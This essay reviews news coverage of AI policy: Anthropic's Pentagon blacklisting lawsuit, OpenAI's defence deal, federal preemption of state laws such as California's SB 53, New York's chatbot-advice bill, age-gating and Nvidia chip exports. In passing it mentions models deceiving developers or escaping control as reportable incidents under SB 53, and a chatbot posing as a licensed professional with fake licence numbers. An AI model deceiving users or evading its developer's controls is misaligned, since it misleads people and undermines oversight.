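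Two days later, Sullivan covered the lawsuit and its supporters in *Anthropic's Pentagon showdown is drawing Silicon Valley into a larger fight* (2026). He reported that 37 researchers had signed an amicus brief, an argument that people outside a case submit to the court. They included 19 people from OpenAI, 10 from Google DeepMind and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. In *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, Nolan (2026) also counted more than 30 employees of the two companies among the signatories.

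Sullivan noted that the researchers signed in their personal capacities, so the brief isn't evidence of what Google or OpenAI wanted. According to the article's summary, major tech companies were also backing Anthropic. Pentagon officials had feared this kind of support. Axios reported that they thought Amodei's public statement was partly an appeal to engineers at rival companies and might "poison the well" for the Pentagon's future dealings with the industry.

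Sullivan thought the case had become a test of whether the government can "effectively blacklist an American AI company" for limiting how customers use its technology. He wrote that the designation, normally reserved for companies in adversary countries, meant that Anthropic could no longer do business with the government or its contractors. Hegseth had announced roughly that, but the power a court later upheld seems narrower.

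The courts have so far disagreed, partly because the Pentagon used two different rules. In August a federal judge in California found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the other designation. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in Defense Department work, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

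Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing national-security functions. The training that Askell described to Sullivan shows that a lab can do this, at least in principle. A company that can teach a model to refuse to deceive people can probably also teach it to refuse to select targets. But this ability doesn't show that Anthropic planned to use it that way, and the company had stated its limits openly in a contract.

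Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, Constantin (2026) reported on 14 October in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive branch.

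### OpenAI's deal and Altman's credibility

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's expulsion. In his 5 March newsletter, *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal once again calls Sam Altman’s credibility into question* (2026), Sullivan compares what Altman said in public that week with what he was doing. On the Friday of the deadline, Altman voiced support for Anthropic at a company meeting and on CNBC. He had reportedly begun talking to the Pentagon that Wednesday about a contract that would let OpenAI replace Anthropic in classified work.

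Sullivan says the deal was announced the day after the deadline. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) puts the announcement late on Friday, the day of the deadline. A New Yorker investigation, as summarised by Hvylya, supports the rest of Sullivan's timeline but gives the Pentagon more of the initiative. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, recalled that he needed alternatives quickly: "I called Sam, and he was willing to jump." Sullivan describes Altman as "positioning his company to supplant its rival’s AI models", which suggests more scheming than Michael's account does.

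The words "once again" in the headline refer to an older reputation, and Sullivan heads the item "Familiar tensions around Sam Altman". He probably meant the doubts that surfaced around November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back within days. Fortune (2025) collected several of these doubts from the journalist Karen Hao's reporting. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told staff she was not "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", and Ilya Sutskever did not think Altman should have his finger on the button. Amodei, now Altman's competitor, was also an early critic. He and his sister Daniela, who left OpenAI in 2020, had described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting".

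Sullivan was justified in questioning Altman's candour. Altman's employees and CNBC's viewers would have interpreted his support for Anthropic's limits differently if they had known he was negotiating to replace Anthropic. He could still have sincerely supported those limits while he negotiated for similar ones.

Sullivan also found it odd that OpenAI's lawyers could secure in days the guarantees that Anthropic's lawyers had failed to get in weeks. He concluded that this "strongly suggests" OpenAI had accepted the same or similar contract language that the Pentagon offered Anthropic at the last minute, which he calls "completely non-binding". Anthropic had rejected that offer because, it said, it came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", OPB reported. Sullivan's inference is plausible, but it is based on timing, and OpenAI might have settled for a different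 kind of protection.

Altman said OpenAI's agreement had more safeguards than any earlier deal for classified AI, including Anthropic's, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Signs AI Deal with Pentagon, Secures 'Safety Stack' that Anthropic Couldn't*. OpenAI would run its models only in the cloud and keep full discretion over its "safety stack", the technical safeguards around them. Running only in the cloud restricts some uses, such as piloting a drone that may lose its connection, but it would not stop anyone from asking the model to pick targets. Altman also said he had asked the Pentagon to offer similar terms to every AI company.

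Altman says OpenAI's agreement requires "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems". This is weaker than requiring a human in the loop, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon that chose its target without human approval.

Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* that Altman, answering questions on X over the weekend, admitted that the deal's "optics don’t look good". Altman then posted a memo saying that OpenAI had been trying to "de-escalate things" but that the result "just looked opportunistic and sloppy". Amodei had called OpenAI's negotiations "safety theater", according to The Information. Fortune (2026) reported that on 5 March he apologised for an internal note attacking OpenAI's behaviour.

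On the Monday after the deal, Altman said the Pentagon had agreed to more explicit language against domestic surveillance, rooted in existing US law. Sullivan asks whether surveillance that existing law permits was exactly what Anthropic had objected to. This is his best point, because Amodei worried that AI can assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, and a promise to obey the law doesn't protect anyone where the law allows this. One addition seems to go further. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Says Pentagon Deal Looked 'Sloppy'* (2026), intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would not be able to rely on OpenAI's services.

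Altman explained the difference between the companies by saying that Anthropic "may have wanted more operational control than we did". Capacity quoted him as saying that the government should make "the key decisions about society". He told employees that they had no say over military operations, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI cannot control Pentagon AI use, says Altman* (2026). This is a respectable view of democratic government, but it is hard to reconcile with promising the public that the Pentagon will not use OpenAI's models in certain ways. If OpenAI has no say over operations, it must rely mainly on the safety stack to keep that promise. Full discretion over the safety stack would let OpenAI do to its own models roughly what Judge Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear from Anthropic.

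## Who should regulate AI companies and chatbots

Ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude can't negotiate limits into a contract, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. They depend on company policies and the law, and most US law written specifically for AI comes from the states. State legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 145, according to The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026).

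"Inside the Trump administration’s dicey play to block states from regulating AI" (26 November 2025) covers the administration's attempt to stop states through preemption, in which federal law or action overrides state law.

### What California stood to lose

California had enacted one of the most important of these laws, SB 53, only two months earlier. It applies to developers of the most capable models and concerns catastrophes in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon, for example, or by escaping its developer's control.

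The bill requires developers to publish their plans for managing such risks and a report on each new frontier model, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* explained when the bill passed. Every three months they must also send the state an assessment of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This may be the most useful requirement, because outsiders otherwise know very little about a model before its release. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat of death or serious injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count as such an incident. The bill also creates CalCompute, a public computing cluster for startups and researchers, according to the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored the bill.

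SB 53 is a mild law that mostly requires companies to disclose risks truthfully. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, that would have required shutdown controls and prohibited the release of unreasonably risky models. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company the size of OpenAI, and Anthropic endorsed the law. Preemption would therefore have saved the labs little money while depriving California of early warnings.

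### Two routes, both doubtful

Congress can override state laws with a federal law. The Senate had already rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation by 99–1 in the summer of 2025, as Senator Markey's office (2025) reminded Democrats in a letter that November. This time David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to add a preemption provision to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that tech lobbyists were also pushing for the provision, and that the aim was to prevent regulation in New York and California.

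The other route was an executive order. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the draft order relied on lawsuits against the states and conditions on federal grants. Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (2025) noted that the order would have "far less teeth" than legislation. To win such a lawsuit, the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law. Congress had passed no general AI safety law that SB 53 could conflict with.

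"Dicey" was a fair word for both routes. On the day Sullivan's story appeared, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Why the Trump Administration’s Latest Approach to AI Deregulation is Dangerous* noted that Senator Brian Schatz had promised Democrats would block the defence bill if it contained the provision. Thirty-six state attorneys general of both parties also opposed the provision, citing scams and harm to mental health in a letter to Congress, according to Particle.news' *Bid to Block State AI Laws Escalates With NDAA Push*.

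Supporters worried mainly about compliance. Marc Andreessen, who opposes slowing AI in general, wrote that a "50-state patchwork is a startup killer", in a post that TechSpot reproduced. The NYU centre, though critical of the order, conceded in *Trump’s Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* that fifty sets of rules are hard for a national company to follow. But the argument is weak against SB 53, whose disclosure rules apply to "the largest AI companies", according to Wiener's office. The law also lets California defer to a federal rule on reporting incidents if that rule is at least as strict.

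Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, made the best objection. He accepted that Congress could in theory override the states, but complained that it had proposed no regulations of its own and "just wanted to block states from doing anything for 10 years". E&E News' *Trump goes to war with states over AI* reported that he called this "an AI amnesty". A single national standard or a moratorium would solve the patchwork of state laws, but a moratorium would leave companies with hardly any AI-specific rules.

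### The order and the states' response

The attempt to block state AI laws through Congress failed within a week of Sullivan's story. On 2 December Scalise said the defence bill "wasn’t the best place" for the provision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Trump signed the executive order on 11 December, and Bullock (2025), a legal analyst, found it "virtually identical" in substance to the leaked draft. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the Justice Department was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, with help from the federal agencies that regulate trade and communications.

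*Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, warned in March that the administration's legal theories might face "significant obstacles in court". But the administration doesn't need to win in court if legislators back down first. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reported that Tennessee lawmakers gutted a frontier-model bill after the White House intervened. In Missouri, opponents of an AI liability bill warned that the state could lose $900 million in federal broadband money. White House officials also pushed for changes in Nebraska, which has a Republican legislature like the other two states, according to Axios' *Scoop: White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026).

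The pressure worked in some places and failed in many others. *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, an article on QOSHE, reports that by June legislators from both parties were regulating chatbots for children and employers' use of AI, and trying to prevent catastrophes. MultiState found that the administration had let state bills on companion chatbots proceed when they protected children, so its real targets were safety laws like California's.

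The White House had meanwhile gone back to Congress. On 20 March it published a four-page framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* called the framework thin on details. A bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan came closer to meeting DeSantis's objection. It would suspend state AI laws for three years but require certain developers to address risks before releasing a model. In June, Axios' *Scoop: White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026) judged that Congress would probably not use this bill, because the White House was negotiating a different package tied to child safety. In September, *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing* (Nolan, 2026) reported that tech leaders were also split over who should regulate advanced AI.

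### Chatbots that give professional advice

Sullivan's *New York lawmakers want AI chatbots to stop pretending to be doctors or lawyers* (Fast Company, 6 March 2026) covers New York's Senate Bill S7263, which addresses the risk that people will follow a chatbot's bad advice. The bill would stop chatbots from giving advice that normally requires a licence in any of 15 fields, from medicine and law to geology and land surveying. People who believe such advice harmed them could sue the chatbot's operator. The operator would also have to label the chatbot as AI, but the label would not protect the operator from a lawsuit.

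A Senate committee had approved the bill 6–0 the week before. Sullivan saw it as part of a shift among legislators, from requiring transparency to asking whether companies should pay for the harm their systems cause. He called this second question "arguably more consequential", and his comparison with other states shows why. The New York bill would let injured users sue without waiting for an official to act. California's AB 489, which covers AI systems that falsely present their information as coming from licensed health professionals, leaves enforcement to the state's healthcare boards and gives patients no right to sue.

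Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who introduced the bill, said a chatbot had posed as a licensed medical professional and given users fake licence numbers, according to *NY Bill Would Ban AI Chatbots From Impersonating Providers*, an article on the nursing site Nurse.org. The sponsors also cited the American Psychological Association's warning that chatbots posing as therapists could drive vulnerable people to self-harm by reinforcing their thinking, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* reported. Sullivan cites a 2025 study in which 13 percent of respondents, and 22 percent of those aged 18 to 21, used chatbots for mental health advice.

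But the headline describes a narrower bill than the one he reports on. Under S7263, an operator could be liable even if the chatbot never pretended to be anyone. It is therefore important to know what counts as advice, which is unclear. TechRadar's *New York lawmakers move to block AI chatbots* gives the example of a chatbot summarising public information about the symptoms of an illness. A worried reader may well decide what to do based on that summary. A cautious operator would probably block such answers too, and people who can't afford a doctor or a lawyer would lose the most.

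*New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws*, a commentary in Bloomberg Government, proposed instead a law that would bar chatbots from falsely claiming to hold a licence or saying falsely that a human professional had checked their answers. This would cover Gonzalez's example and conflict less with the First Amendment, but it would not help someone harmed by bad advice from an honestly labelled chatbot. Existing law already covers some false claims. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered the company DoNotPay to stop saying that its AI service worked like a human lawyer, according to the law firm Dechert.

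According to the commentary, the bill also leaves a gap in liability because it exempts a developer that licenses its model to another company, even though the developer usually controls how the model was trained and what it refuses to do. A small clinic could be sued over the chatbot on its website while the lab that built the underlying model was exempt. Presumably a lab that runs its own chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, would still be liable for it.

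In April, Dechert called the bill's future uncertain and noted that a similar one in Virginia had died in committee.

### Telling a teenager from an adult

Legislators and companies find it easier to agree on protecting children, but companies first have to identify which users are children. In *OpenAI’s delayed ‘adult mode’ underscores the challenges of age-gating AI*, published by Fast Company on 11 March 2026, Sullivan explains that OpenAI uses an AI model to estimate users' ages from their prompts and the images or video they generate. If the estimate suggests that a user may be a minor, ChatGPT restricts violent content and romantic role-play, among other things. Users the model misclassifies can confirm their age through an outside company, Persona.

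In return, OpenAI wanted to give verified adults more freedom, including access to erotica. Sam Altman announced the plan in October 2025. He said the company had restricted ChatGPT heavily to protect people with mental health problems, which made it less useful and enjoyable for many others, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* (2026). The feature was due in December, but OpenAI postponed it twice.

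Sullivan asks how a model can tell a 16-year-old in high school from a 19-year-old in college when both talk to ChatGPT about similar things. Mistaking a child for an adult is also much harder to correct than the reverse, because the child has every reason to keep quiet, while an adult has a reason to prove their age. OpenAI could reduce this problem by asking everyone who wants adult mode for proof of age, though many adults would be reluctant to identify themselves to read erotica.

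Sullivan inferred the link between this difficulty and the delay. OpenAI referred him to a statement that it was concentrating on other improvements, such as intelligence and personality, and told Axios that "getting the experience right will take more time". Later reports partly support him. TechRound described headlines saying that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely, and listed age verification among the causes, along with concerns inside the company about the effect on society. Sullivan was too optimistic about the timing, as he wrote that the feature was still expected that quarter.

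Even without adult mode, OpenAI needs to estimate users' ages, because teenagers already use ChatGPT. The NYU centre argued in *AI Chatbots' Coming Age-Verification Headache* that the planned move into erotica made reliable age checks urgent. Cancelling the erotica makes errors less harmful, but a teenager the system classifies as an adult still misses the protections OpenAI designed for minors.

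### Nvidia's chips and the executives' silence

The federal government, not the states, decides which chips American companies may export, so a company that wants to change the rules has to persuade federal officials. Sullivan's *Nvidia's Washington charm offensive has paid off big*, published in Fast Company on 10 December 2025, is about Nvidia's success in doing so.

That April, the administration had stopped Nvidia from selling a chip designed for China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then travelled with Trump, testified before Congress and courted allies in the White House, according to OODA Loop's *How Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*, a summary of New York Times reporting. He also met Republican senators behind closed doors in December. Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, accused him of lobbying "in secret rather than explain himself",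 Brown (2025) reported. On 8 December Trump said Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip up to six times more powerful than the best one it had previously been allowed to sell there. The US would take 25 percent of the sales, and the chips would pass through the country for a security review. Nvidia still could not sell China its most powerful chips.

Sullivan judged that, for Trump, doing business with China is fine "under the right, lucrative conditions". The 25 percent payment to the US Treasury deserves that sarcasm, because it does nothing to address critics' fear that China would use the chips to develop AI that threatened American security (Boak, 2025). But the administration also had a strategic reason. It wanted to make Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei compete with Nvidia in their home market, where Chinese companies that bought H200s might otherwise have bought Huawei's chips.

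The Chinese government seems to have understood this as well. Sullivan's *After Nvidia's White House 'coup,' China may not be buying* reported on 11 December that it planned to let only a few trusted companies and research organisations import the chips, because Xi Jinping wanted Chinese firms to buy domestic ones. The next day Sacks himself said that China was "rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Semafor's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang a bargaining chip in China* reported that Nvidia had still sold no H200s in China by Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026. The lobbying had changed American policy, but it was premature to say that it had "paid off big".

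In January Sullivan wrote about what executives were unwilling to say about Trump. Federal immigration agents had killed two US citizens, Renee Good and Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis that month. Sullivan's 29 January story, *Big Tech CEOs' tortured statements on ICE in Minnesota* (ICE is Immigration and Customs Enforcement), reported that the heads of Google, Meta and Microsoft had said nothing, and neither had Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos. Apple's Tim Cook attended a White House screening of a documentary about Melania Trump on the day Pretti died, and later called for de-escalation.

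Sullivan's headline also calls the industry "captured by Trump", which implies that the government has power over the industry. His Nvidia story described something closer to regulatory capture, in which an industry has power over its regulators. Both can be true, since a company that has won a favour from Trump has something to lose by criticising him.

Executives had other reasons for silence. They have a duty to shareholders, and retaliation from Washington could hurt the share price and put employees at risk (Fortune, 2026). Only 34 of the 550 senior executives CNBC surveyed answered. Nearly a fifth of those said they were worried about a backlash from the administration, according to a second Fortune article (2026), but that is only six or seven people, and the survey covered business in general.

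The leaders of AI labs were more outspoken than most. Dario Amodei called the events a "horror", and Anthropic said it had no contracts with ICE, according to The Star's *As tech chiefs woo Trump, Silicon Valley seethes over Minneapolis shootings* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told OpenAI's staff there was "a big difference between deporting violent criminals and what’s happening now", but called Trump "a very strong leader" in the same message. Amodei also expressed confidence in the president alongside his criticism, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic and OpenAI chiefs criticise ICE actions, express support for Trump*. Any influence Trump may have had over Amodei in January did not last, because four weeks later Amodei refused the Pentagon's demand.
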